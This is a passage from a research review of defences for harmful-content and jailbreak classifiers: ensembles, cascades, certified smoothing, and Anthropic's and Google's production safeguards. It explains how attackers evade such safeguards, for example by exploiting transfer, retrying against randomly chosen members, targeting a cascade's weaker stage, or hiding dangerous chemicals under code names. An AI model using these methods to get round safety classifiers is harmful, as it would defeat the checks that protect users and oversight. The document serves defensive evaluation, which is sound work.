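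Rewriting also takes a lot of computation, because an 8-billion-parameter language model has to write several new versions of every post and the five classifiers then have to score them all. Chai and colleagues consider the system efficient enough for practical use. But the language model is far larger than the classifiers it supports, and none of the competing defences had Llama judge the posts directly. A guard model of the same size might perform as well in a single pass.

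The results also come from the team that designed ARHOCD. Two of its members, Li and Chai, had earlier built ARText, so overlapping teams designed the two systems being compared.

### Text that language models write or reword

TREPAT is the only one of the four attacks that uses a language model, and it uses the model mainly to generate small edits. Text that a model rewrites freely can be harder or easier to catch, depending on the classifier and the prompt. In earlier studies that Chai and colleagues review, language-model rewrites evaded a BERT misinformation classifier 15.7% of the time and HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier, 90.7% of the time.

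A more recent study, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, tested detectors separately, so it doesn't show how much a combination of them would have caught. It repeated an earlier study of hate speech that language models generate and then modify to avoid detection, using 10,953 usable texts from nine models. It also repeated two kinds of automated hate campaign. The original study had slightly overestimated the detectors' weaknesses, but its main findings held. OpenAI's current moderation model resisted the campaigns only slightly better than its predecessor. Some of the labels are doubtful, because GPT-5-mini assigned them and agreed with human annotators on 87.6% of a sample of 900.

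The same study found that safeguards in the language models now stop them from producing much of this material. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced no hateful texts, even with two jailbreak prompts that had worked on GPT-4 in the original study. Attackers can avoid these safeguards by choosing another model. Mistral-Instruct, a freely available model with 7 billion parameters, produced 1,253 hateful texts in 1,836 attempts, more than any other model in the study.

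## Does the protection last when the attacker knows about the ensemble?

An ensemble can stop many texts that someone tuned to fool a single classifier. Tests on images suggest it offers far less protection once an attacker targets the ensemble as a whole. In one test, an ensemble's accuracy under attack fell from 48% to zero when other researchers attacked it more thoroughly. Some voting methods for text come with a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only limited word changes, not paraphrase.

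### Fooling several models with one text

The argument for ensembles is that an attacker has to fool most of the members with the same text. If a reworded insult has a 30% chance of fooling each of five classifiers, and their errors are independent, it gets past a majority vote only 16% of the time. *ATHENA* (2020) applies this reasoning to images, giving each member a differently transformed version of the picture. No set of two or three transformations stopped every attack, but the members of a large and varied set can make up for one another's weaknesses.

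The objection is that similar classifiers share weaknesses, so one change of wording can fool many of them, which is called transfer. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, measured transfer with TextFooler, a program that swaps words for synonyms. TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.9% to 13.6% while changing about 6% of the words. They then gave reviews that had fooled one model to two others. The table shows the percentage of these reviews that the other models misclassified.

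| Reviews tuned against | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | – | 15.1 | 9.8 |
| Recurrent network | 25.1 | – | 12.1 |
| BERT | 15.9 | 14.9 | – |
| Nothing (unaltered reviews) | 10.8 | 10.2 | 9.1 |

Most of these rates are only a few points above the models' ordinary error rates. A majority vote of the three models would have stopped at least 63% of the altered reviews, whichever model the attacker had tuned them against. Texts tuned against BERT, the most accurate model, transferred best in only one of four comparisons, although Jin and colleagues say that these texts transferred best.

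Transfer was higher on a language inference task, where the other models misclassified 32–51% of the altered texts. Some of those answers may have been right, because swapping a word can change the correct label. If "a kid is running" becomes "a girl is running", a picture caption that mentions only a kid no longer implies the sentence. Human judges gave the altered and original texts the same label only 85% of the time.

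These models date from 2019 and probably differ more from one another than current language models do. Attacks transferred much more often between the current moderators that Jian and colleagues tested, but their attack rewrote whole posts, so the difference may reflect the attack as well as the models. Transfer rates understate what an informed attacker can do, because each attack in these tests targeted only one model.

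### Combined defences for images

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) examined whether several weak defences could combine into a strong one. It tested three combinations on images of handwritten digits or small photographs, and attacks designed for each combination defeated all three.

The combinations did make the attacker alter the images more. With three separate detectors, any of which could reject an image, the attacker had to make changes 60% larger than with no defence, but people still couldn't see them. An ensemble of specialists raised the required change by 81%. A system that compared the classifier's predictions on simplified versions of an image did little better than its strongest component on digits, and did worse than that component on photographs.

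This is partly due to transfer, where images made to fool one detector also fool another. The three detectors came from teams led by Gong, Metzen and Feinman. Images made to fool Gong's detector also fooled Feinman's 96% of the time, and images made to fool Metzen's also fooled Feinman's 92% of the time, so adding Feinman's detector to the other two helped very little. Images made to fool Feinman's detector fooled the other two only about 20% of the time.

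Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to reduce transfer by training the members together. Each member still had to give the right answer the highest probability, but the training rewarded members for spreading the rest over different wrong answers from one another. For a picture of a dog, one model might give some probability to "frog" and "ship", and another to "truck" and "cat". A change to the picture that pushed one model towards "frog" would then be less likely to push the others towards "frog" too.

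Under a standard attack on small photographs, the three-member ensemble was 48.4% accurate, compared with 23.4% for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. It was also slightly more accurate on unaltered photographs.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested the same trained ensemble with the same limit on how much an image could change. Pang and colleagues had stopped their attack after ten steps, while it was still improving. Letting it run until it stopped improving reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 10%, and repeating it lowered that to 7%. Adding a different kind of attack reduced accuracy to zero.

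The re-evaluation covered thirteen defences, including two other ensembles, and weakened all of them. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the three ensembles under attack.

| How the members differ | First reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| They favour different wrong answers (Pang and colleagues) | 48.4 | 0 |
| Each learns a different yes-or-no grouping of the classes | 57 | under 5 |
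| They store numbers with different precision | 13.5 | 1.5 |

The last result is worse than it looks, because the original test had allowed about three times as much change to each image.

### What carries over to text

These numbers don't predict how a text ensemble would perform. An image attacker can adjust every pixel by an invisible amount, while a text attacker has to change whole characters or words and keep the meaning clear. A 60% increase in the change needed is invisible in a photograph but might ruin a short message. However, a text attacker can also replace every word, which has no close equivalent in these image tests.

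The general reasoning carries over because an ensemble returns one verdict, however many members it has, so an attacker who can test texts against it can treat it as a single classifier. If texts that fool one member rarely fool the others, the search is harder, but a text that fools the whole ensemble may still exist. ARHOCD's low attack success rates, for example, were measured on texts that nobody had tuned against the complete system.

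Pang and colleagues' training method can't be applied directly to a classifier that answers only "harmful" or "harmless", because each text has just one wrong answer and the ensemble's members can't favour different wrong answers. The method would need a classifier that chooses among several categories.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend testing practices that also suit text. Testers should continue an attack until extra effort stops helping, and repeat it if any part is random. They should use attacks that work in different ways, since similar ones tend to fail together, and test the complete system, including any step that cleans the input first. Good results on a fixed test usually overstate the protection against an attacker who adapts, including for safeguards on current language models.

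Tramèr and colleagues also say that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. This is less true now, since the language model that attacked Jian and colleagues' moderators revised its own strategy for each moderator.

*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) says that these stricter standards have greatly reduced the number of weak defences that attract attention, and that adversarial training is one of the few methods that kept some advantage under them.

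### Choosing members at random

Some systems, such as BAGEL and NVIDIA's AEGIS, choose members at random for each text, so an attacker doesn't know which members will classify the next submission. Like SHIELD's random weights, this also makes the feedback less consistent.

An attacker can still look for wording that fools most of the members. If the system picks one member at random for each submission, a text's chance of passing equals the share of members it fools. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. A text that fools one member in five will need five submissions on average to pass.

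| Attempts | One random member of five | Majority vote of all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 67% | 0% |
| 10 | 89% | 0% |

Against a persistent user, a single random member can therefore be weaker than a fixed vote. Using more members per text reduces the problem. If five randomly chosen members out of nine vote, a text that fools three of the nine passes 12% of the time, but has a 72% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Reusing the earlier verdict for repeated or nearly identical texts would limit the benefit of retrying.

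Random selection can also make a defence look stronger than it is. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), Pinot and colleagues had reported a gain of about 15% in accuracy under attack for image classifiers chosen at random. The paper questions whether the gain was real, because the standard attack used in such tests can miss changes to an image that would fool the classifiers. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that other researchers had since broken the training method behind that gain. It also derives conditions under which random selection does help, and proposes a new training method. A fair test has to measure a random defence's average performance over many draws.

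### Guarantees from voting over changed copies

Another approach, called certified robustness, is to prove that no change of a certain kind can alter the verdict. One way to do this, randomized smoothing, needs only one classifier. The system classifies many randomly changed copies of a text and takes a vote. ARHOCD's rewrites work in a similar way, but the random changes in randomized smoothing follow known probabilities, which makes a proof possible.

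Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, replace each word at random with one from a list of up to 100 related words. If "idiot" and "fool" have the same list, "You idiot" and "You fool" produce the same copies with the same probabilities, so the vote has to come out the same. If the lists only partly overlap, a swap can shift each verdict's share of the votes by at most *q*, where

*q* = 1 − (the overlaps of all the swapped words, multiplied together)

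The verdict is safe if the winner's share exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2*q*. Suppose 90% of copies are flagged and 10% pass, a margin of 0.80. If the attacker can swap two words, each with an overlap of 0.9, then *q* is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and 2*q* is 0.38, well below the margin. With five such words, 2*q* is about 0.82, which exceeds the margin, so the guarantee fails.

Longer lists overlap more but distort the text. The table gives results, in percent, for a small neural network on film reviews. Certified accuracy is the share of reviews that the system classified correctly and proved safe from any combination of permitted swaps.

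| Maximum list length | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5 | 65.6 |
| 100 | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| 1,000 | 67.5 | 65.1 |

With BERT, certified accuracy reached 87.35%. On Amazon reviews, the small network managed only 24.9%, although earlier methods had reached just 14%.

SAFER's guarantee covers only synonyms in a table fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover misspellings or new slang. It may also miss some of TextFooler's swaps, because the table includes words with a similarity score of at least 0.8, while TextFooler normally accepts words above 0.7.

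*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes RanMASK, which removes the need for a synonym table by hiding a random selection of words in each copy. The attacker's changes can affect a copy only if at least one changed word is still visible. The guarantee covers any replacement for a word, including a misspelling, but only up to a limited number of changed words.

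Suppose RanMASK hides 36 of a text's 40 words in each copy. The table covers the worst case, in which the classifier mislabels every copy that shows a changed word.

| Words changed | Copies showing a changed word | Share of votes needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | more than 60% |
| 3 | 28% | more than 78% |
| 5 | 43% | more than 93% |
| 7 | 55% | no guarantee possible |

Zeng and colleagues use a less strict condition. They reason that some copies showing a changed word would have been wrong anyway, and estimate that share from the overall vote. By this estimate, about 87% of the votes would be enough for five changed words. But an attacker chooses which words to change. Copies that show the word "idiot" are more likely than average to be flagged, so changing that word can lose more correct votes than estimated. Their reported figures are therefore estimates, not strict guarantees.

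On a news-topic dataset, RanMASK certified more than half of the texts against changes to any five words. Its ordinary accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 96.2% for a version that hid fewer words and certified only one change. On short film reviews labelled as positive or negative, it could certify at most two changes, and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 83.3%. With 90% of the words in these reviews hidden, it was only about as accurate as chance.

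Moderation is probably more like classifying the film reviews than classifying the news. Clues to a news topic occur throughout an article, but a post may be abusive because of a single word. If RanMASK hides 90% of the words, only one copy in ten shows that word.

RanMASK also did well in ordinary attack tests, though some of its success came from confusing the attack program. Under TextFooler, its accuracy on news was 55.1% with a majority vote and 42.7% with averaged scores, compared with 15.8% for an undefended model. Zeng and colleagues explain that a vote can mislead programs that search for small changes in the score. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that another attack, MAYA, reduced RanMASK's accuracy to 19.8%.

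*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) reports that a similar masking model resisted attacks best when it used a single randomly masked copy of the text, and became more vulnerable as it averaged more copies. This is another warning sign, because averaging more copies should have helped if masking had removed the effect of the attack.

### Why paraphrase falls outside the guarantee

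RanMASK compares two texts word by word and assumes they have the same length. "You are an idiot" and "Whoever taught you to think owes you a refund" have almost no matching words under that comparison. Adding even one word at the start shifts every later word by one place, so nearly all of them may count as changed.

A guaranteed verdict can also be wrong. If the classifier labels every random copy of a veiled threat as harmless, the system will certify "harmless" with a large margin. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a similar case with images, in which an attack made changes outside the guaranteed limits and obtained a false certificate for the wrong answer.

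Recent work has extended these methods but has not solved paraphrase. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts smoothing to large language models by masking some words and substituting similar ones, but it still handles only changes to a few words. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion at an adjustable rate. Deletion handles changes in length better than masking because deleting an inserted word restores the original text.

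*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) shows how much a broader guarantee can reduce accuracy in a classifier that reads text and images together. The table gives accuracy, in percent, when the system randomly replaces part of the text before classification and leaves the image unchanged.

| Share of text replaced | Replacements anywhere | Replacements only in text added at the end |
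|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 75.7 | 100 |
| 25% | 32.4 | 94.9 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 88.8 |

Random replacement throughout a prompt soon destroys its meaning, so the paper certifies only against text that an attacker adds to the end, which leaves the original request intact. This guarantee helps against adversarial suffixes but doesn't cover a reworded request. *Position* (2025) makes the general point in its subtitle, "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security".

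### What several models add to a guarantee

Randomized smoothing can use an ensemble to classify each copy. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) tested this on images, using random noise instead of word changes. Averaging several models makes the predictions vary less from copy to copy, so the correct label tends to win by a larger margin, which supports a stronger guarantee.

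Averaging divides the variance from the noise by the effective number of votes, so the benefit levels off here too. With ten models, the average size of the change the system could certify rose by 3–21% on small photographs, depending on how the models were trained. Three to five models provided most of the gain.

Adding models also increased the certified change more than adding noisy copies did. In one example, replacing a single model with 50 raised its expected size by 191%, while giving the single model 50 times as many noisy copies raised it by 28%, because more copies make the estimate of the margin more precise but don't widen the margin.

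How the members disagree also matters. *Multi-head Ensemble of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) summarises a proof by Yang and colleagues that an ensemble is certifiably robust only if its members are confident in the right answer and the same small change to the input pushes their scores in different directions. Yang and colleagues' training method encourages both properties, but it starts with fully trained models and trains them for just as long again.

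Nobody has shown that these gains carry over to reworded text. Horváth and colleagues say that even for images, their results do not yet extend to realistic changes. They also warn that someone could use such guarantees to convince regulators that a system is safer than it is.

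## What does an ensemble cost, and which combination rule fits which use?

Running three classifiers of the same size on every text takes three times the computation of running one. Depending on the combination rule, an ensemble can catch more harmful texts, raise fewer false alarms, or stop before every classifier has run. The largest published savings in computation come from cascades, in which a classifier that needs little computation screens every text and passes only some of them to one that needs more. Anthropic and Google have both published tests of cascades designed to protect their chatbots.

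### Four rules, a million texts

Suppose a platform screens a million texts, of which 1% are harmful. It has three detectors, each of which misses 10% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Their errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful texts missed | False alarms | Precision | Detectors run per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1,000 | 19,800 | 31% | 1 |
| Flag if any detector flags | 10 | 58,220 | 15% | 2.92 |
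| Flag if a majority flags | 280 | 1,172 | 89% | 2.04 |
| Flag only if all flag | 2,710 | 8 | 99.9% | 1.04 |

The last column assumes that the detectors run one after another and that the system stops once the outcome is certain. If all three must flag a text, the system can stop at the first "harmless" verdict, so most texts need only one detector. Under the "any flags" rule, the system has to run all three on nearly every harmless text.

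A majority vote makes fewer errors of both kinds than one detector. The "any flags" rule catches 270 more harmful texts than the majority vote but raises about 57,000 more false alarms, or 211 for each extra catch. It is the better rule only if a miss does more than 211 times the damage of a false alarm. That could be true of bomb threats if a false alarm takes a reviewer a few seconds, but probably not if the platform deletes flagged posts automatically. The ratio rises as harmful texts become rarer. If one text in a thousand is harmful, the rule raises about 2,100 false alarms for each extra catch.

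Compared with a majority vote, requiring all three detectors to agree raises 1,164 fewer false alarms but misses 2,430 more harmful texts. This rule suits actions for which one false alarm is worse than about two misses, such as closing an account without human review.

When detectors make the same errors, the combination rules give more similar results. The next table assumes that the three detectors share one outcome on 40% of texts, as in the earlier example of correlated votes.

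| Rule | Harmful texts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1,000 | 19,800 |
| Any | 406 | 42,852 |
| Majority | 568 | 8,623 |
| All | 2,026 | 7,925 |

The majority vote now misses twice as many harmful texts as before and raises seven times as many false alarms. The differences between rules are all 40% smaller. But each extra harmful text caught under "any flags" still brings 211 more false alarms, because the rules differ only on texts where the detectors disagree. In this example, correlation makes the choice of rule matter less but doesn't change which rule is best.

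The detectors' thresholds are also fixed in these figures. An operator using the "any flags" rule could raise each threshold to reduce false alarms, so a fair comparison requires the same false positive rate for every rule.

### A test with web agents

A web agent is a language model that browses websites and acts for a user, so a prompt injection on a page can make it leak personal data or click on something harmful. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five text detectors on 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless passages, and five image detectors on 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images. GPT-4o, prompted to look for attacks, was the best single detector for both text and images.

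| Rule | Malicious texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Malicious images caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 27.7 | 0.1 | 38.1 | 0.2 |
| Any of five flags | 30.8 | 1.7 | 49.8 | 13.8 |
| Majority of five flags | 5.9 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |

As in the calculation, the "any flags" rule caught the most attacks and raised the most false alarms. The majority vote did far worse than in the calculation because weak detectors outvoted better ones, as in Ting and Witten's tests. Two of the five text detectors caught no malicious passages, so a malicious passage got a majority only when the other three all flagged it.

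On text, the "any flags" rule caught 31 more malicious passages than GPT-4o alone but raised 43 more false alarms. If only 1% of passages were malicious, the rule would raise about 50 extra false alarms for each extra malicious passage it caught.

Of the 390 malicious passages without an explicit instruction, the "any flags" rule caught only 17. When Liu and colleagues also rewrote one set of planted comments by hand to remove the explicit instructions, the share GPT-4o caught fell from 70.2% to 35.7%.

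False alarms also add up when a system checks a page piece by piece. The "any flags" rule wrongly flagged 2.5% of harmless comments and issue reports. A page has an average of 6.7 of these, so Liu and colleagues estimate that the rule would wrongly flag about 15.5% of harmless pages, assuming independent errors.

### A threshold that didn't carry over

A threshold that works on one set of texts may not work on another. *GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) averages the scores of three small neural networks that detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. One network raises few false alarms, and another catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The third sorts prompts into 14 kinds of attack and a harmless class, and its score is its estimate of how likely the prompt is to be an attack.

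| Test set | Threshold | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts written by a language model | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| The same 50 prompts | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors | 0.80 | 0.71 |

Changing only the threshold raised F1 by 0.15 on the 50 prompts. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that some of these prompts may resemble attacks in the training data. On JBB-Behaviors, a public jailbreak benchmark that they kept out of training, the best threshold was different and the result was much lower.

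Even the lower score is inflated, because the researchers chose the 0.80 threshold by trying many values on the test prompts themselves. At that setting, GuardNet caught 85% of the harmful prompts but wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones. If half the prompts were harmful, as these figures imply, flagging everything would score 0.67. An operator needs one set of texts from its own traffic to choose the threshold and a separate set to test it.

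### How a cascade saves computation

If a cheap model screens every text and passes some on to a costly model, then

average cost per text = cost of cheap model + share passed on × cost of costly model

Suppose the cheap model costs a third as much to run as the expensive one and passes 10% of texts on to it. The cascade then costs 43% (0.33 + 0.10) as much as running the expensive model on every text. The cheap model accounts for 77% of that cost, so a cheaper first model could save much more than passing on fewer texts would.

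In the usual cascade, a text that the first model clears never reaches the second, which takes more compute to run, so the cascade misses every harmful text that the first model misses. If the first model misses 2% of 10,000 harmful texts, 200 get through. If the second model misses 10% of harmful texts, independently of the first, it misses 980 of the remaining 9,800, for a total of 1,180. The total would be lower if the two models tended to miss the same texts, and could be as low as 1,000 if the second model would have missed all 200 anyway.

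Developers can limit the damage by giving the lightweight model a low threshold. A false alarm at this stage uses some extra computation but doesn't block anyone's text. Evasion is harder to prevent, because an attacker needs to fool only one of the two models and can concentrate on the weaker one.

### Learning which classifier to run next

A fixed cascade uses the same rules for every text. In *PPO-CIS*, Bodaghi, Fung and Schmitt (2026) instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, to train a controller that chooses among eight toxicity classifiers. The controller starts with the faster classifiers and, after each score, can run another or give a verdict. A "nontoxic" verdict at this stage is final, while a "toxic" one sends the text to the slower, more accurate classifiers. The controller earns 10 points for a correct verdict and loses 20 for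 a wrong one, with a further adjustment for speed.

The researchers tested the system on 5,000 texts from AugmenToxic, a dataset of mostly machine-written toxic comments and human-written harmless ones, and on 2,000 machine-written statements from ToxiGen.

| System | Accuracy, AugmenToxic (%) | Texts per second | Accuracy, ToxiGen (%) | Texts per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate single classifier | 93.2 | 4.6 | 93.9 | 4.1 |
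| Fastest single classifier | 90.3 | 270 | 90.1 | 53 |
| Most accurate fixed cascade | 96.2 | 43 | 97.1 | 29 |
| PPO-CIS | 98.2 | 384 | 97.0 | 296 |

PPO-CIS combined high accuracy with high speed, although one fixed cascade was very slightly more accurate on ToxiGen. The reported speeds are doubtful. PPO-CIS has to run at least one classifier on each text, yet it appears faster than the fastest classifier. Its average delay on AugmenToxic, 0.0052 seconds, implies about 192 texts per second, half the reported figure, whereas the delays and speeds for the single classifiers agree. Bodaghi and colleagues also report 86 texts per second for a fixed cascade whose first classifier handles fewer than five per second. They probably did not time every system in the same way. Even at 192 texts per second, PPO-CIS would be more than four times as fast as the most accurate fixed cascade.

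Half the texts in each test set were toxic. On AugmenToxic, PPO-CIS missed 1.9% of toxic texts and wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless ones. At those rates, if only 1% of texts were toxic, about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. The researchers did not test it on text altered to evade detection.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A set of written rules, the "constitution", guides the creation of their training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the classifiers.

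- **Last generation:** one classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads Claude's answer on its own.
- **Exchange classifier:** one classifier reads the answer together with the prompt.
- **Two-stage cascade:** a small exchange classifier screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one.
- **Production version:** a linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum of Claude's internal activity, screens everything. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For that traffic, the final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

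The exchange classifier was a response to attacks that exploited the separate classification of prompts and answers. In one, the attacker asked Claude to use harmless code names for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked innocent when classified without the prompt.

The table compares the four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

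| Version | Computation (last generation = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Production version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

The last reduction follows from the cost formula. The probe adds almost no compute because it reads internal activity that Claude produces anyway, so the production version uses about 5.5% as much compute as running the Haiku classifier on everything. The two-stage cascade uses about 43% as much, roughly eight times the production version's share. Most of the earlier drop from 150 to 27.8 came from a more efficient large classifier, which cut compute threefold. The cascade cut it by a further factor of about 1.8.

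The production version also works as an ensemble, because the probe's score still counts toward the decision after the Haiku classifier has run. On about 7,000 saved jailbreak attempts, the probe and the Haiku classifier together let through fewer attacks than two ordinary classifiers did. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the other ordinary classifier's scores were. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weights for this comparison on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.

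The attack tests were more demanding than a fixed test because human testers competed for bounties of up to $35,000 and could keep revising their attacks against the complete system. In an estimated 1,736 hours, they found one serious vulnerability in the production version, and no attack produced answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail.

However, the counts are too small to rank the versions reliably. If the production version were as vulnerable as the two-stage cascade, 198,000 attempts would still have turned up at most one vulnerability about 48% of the time. The bounty rules, the protected Claude model and some of the questions also changed between tests. Outside the bounty programme, experts with automated tools did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, which work on most questions in a domain.

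The production version flagged 0.05% of a month's traffic in a trial alongside the live service, but this isn't a false positive rate because it includes any correct flags. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with 0.38% for the original system. That figure is an increase in refusals, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured on only 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues' own rebuilt version of the older system refused 0.073%, which is much closer to the production version's rate. The two-stage cascade refused less than the production version.

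### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a different kind of cascade to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. A probe scores each prompt using the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the score is very low or very high, the cascade accepts the probe's classification. Otherwise, a separate run of a language model classifies the prompt. This saves computation on obvious attacks as well as obviously harmless prompts, but the language model can't correct the probe's confident false alarms or confident misses.

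The table shows error rates, in percent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge and for two probes working alone.

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Simple linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1 | 6.7 | 11.4 |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6 | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1 | 3.0 | 99.1 |
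| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 13.5 | 26.3 | 63.3 |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 20.7 | 42.5 | 47.6 |
| Weighted error | 2.04 | 2.64 | 6.18 |

A first stage can fail badly on an unfamiliar kind of text, as the linear probe did. It was trained only on short prompts and averaged its score over the whole text, so a harmful request buried in a huge codebase barely changed the result. The selected probe was also trained on short prompts, but its score depends on the most suspicious short stretch of text.

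The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. The researchers also report that a cascade could beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. Sending 8% of prompts would cost about one-twelfth as much as using Flash alone if those prompts were of average length, so the one-fiftieth figure presumably refers to a setting that sends fewer or shorter prompts.

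The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking of the best systems is uncertain. The main tests cover only cyberattack prompts, not the chatbot's answers. Google has deployed probes in Gemini that were informed by this work, but the paper's main results do not include a refusal rate for live traffic. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not greatly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

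### Delay, explanations and upkeep

If an ensemble runs its members at the same time, the user waits for the slowest one. A cascade has a short average delay, but texts it passes to the second model take the time of both models combined.

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, measured delay and accuracy for several kinds of guardrail. The next table gives F1 scores for some of them. WildJailbreak and the long prompts contain attacks, while PHTest contains harmless prompts that look harmful, so a high score there means few false alarms. The delay is the average over the attack tests.

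| Guardrail | WildJailbreak | Long prompts | PHTest | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI's service | 0.843 | 1.000 | 0.920 | 0.05 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.608 | 0.432 | 0.896 | 0.28 |
| Llama Guard | 0.636 | 0.494 | 0.971 | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, short instructions | 0.906 | 0.546 | 0.873 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step-by-step reasoning | 0.895 | 0.769 | 0.857 | 8.6 |

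Kuamr and colleagues argue that stronger protection always reduces usefulness, raises more false alarms or adds delay. Their results show that such trade-offs are common, but not that they are unavoidable. Step-by-step reasoning improved Claude's results on long prompts, slightly worsened them on the other two sets and made it four times slower. Enkrypt's service beat Llama Guard on both attack sets with a twentieth of the delay, though it raised more false alarms on PHTest. Kuamr and colleagues work for Enkrypt and assembled the long prompts themselves, so the service's perfect score on those prompts needs independent confirmation.

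The combination rule also affects what an operator can tell a user whose post was removed. Under "any flags", the operator can name the detector that flagged the post and the kind of harm it is built to detect. Averages and learned weights are harder to explain. A language model can generate reasons for its decision, but Neves and colleagues warn that these may be made up. An operator could limit the delay and cost by requesting written explanations only for flagged texts, which would be about 1% of texts in the example with independent detectors and a majority vote.

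Every member of an ensemble also needs upkeep, and a supplier's update to one member may mean recalibrating the whole ensemble. A probe depends on the internal activity of one language model, so a new version of that model probably needs a new probe. Training data can also become unavailable. When Neves and colleagues removed data with overly restrictive licences, the F1 of one of their networks fell by about 0.16. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could create jailbreaks, and a system with more parts has more places for such bugs.

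### One better model for the same cost

Running three classifiers of equal size takes about as much compute as running one classifier three times as large, so an operator should compare the ensemble with that larger model, trained on the same data and set to the same false positive rate. None of these studies made that comparison, but several made similar ones.

GuardNet's three networks have a combined 47 million parameters. On JBB-Behaviors, the ensemble's best F1 of 0.714 beat three single detectors with 184 million parameters each, though the closest scored 0.701. Mistral-7B, a much larger language model, scored 0.828 but took about 400 times as long as the ensemble on the same hardware. A small ensemble can match a somewhat larger model, but a far larger model may still be better if the operator can accept the longer running time.

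Better design can also help more than adding classifiers. Anthropic's single exchange classifier had about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as the pair of classifiers it replaced and used 50% more computation, although the vulnerability comparison is uncertain because the counts were small. Its more efficient successor would use half as much computation as the pair, but the researchers did not publish an attack test of that classifier alone. In Google's tests, a typical training run of the best probe design had less than half the weighted error of a typical simple linear probe and needed almost the same computation to run. In Nasrabadi's banking system, one medium-sized model did slightly better than six small specialists.

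For small classifiers, human review can cost far more than computation. Bodaghi and colleagues rented a machine for $1.10 an hour, on which their most accurate classifier screened 4.6 texts per second. A million texts would take about 60 hours and cost $66. In the example of a million texts, replacing one detector with a majority vote of three would add about $70 of computation at that rate. It would remove about 18,600 false alarms if errors were independent, or 11,200 with the shared outcomes. At 30 seconds per false alarm, that would save 155 or 93 hours of review.

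An ensemble that needs little computation can lose these savings if it wrongly flags about three in ten harmless prompts, as BAGEL does. The extra computation matters more when the judges are large language models, and GovTech's live service uses only one such judge.
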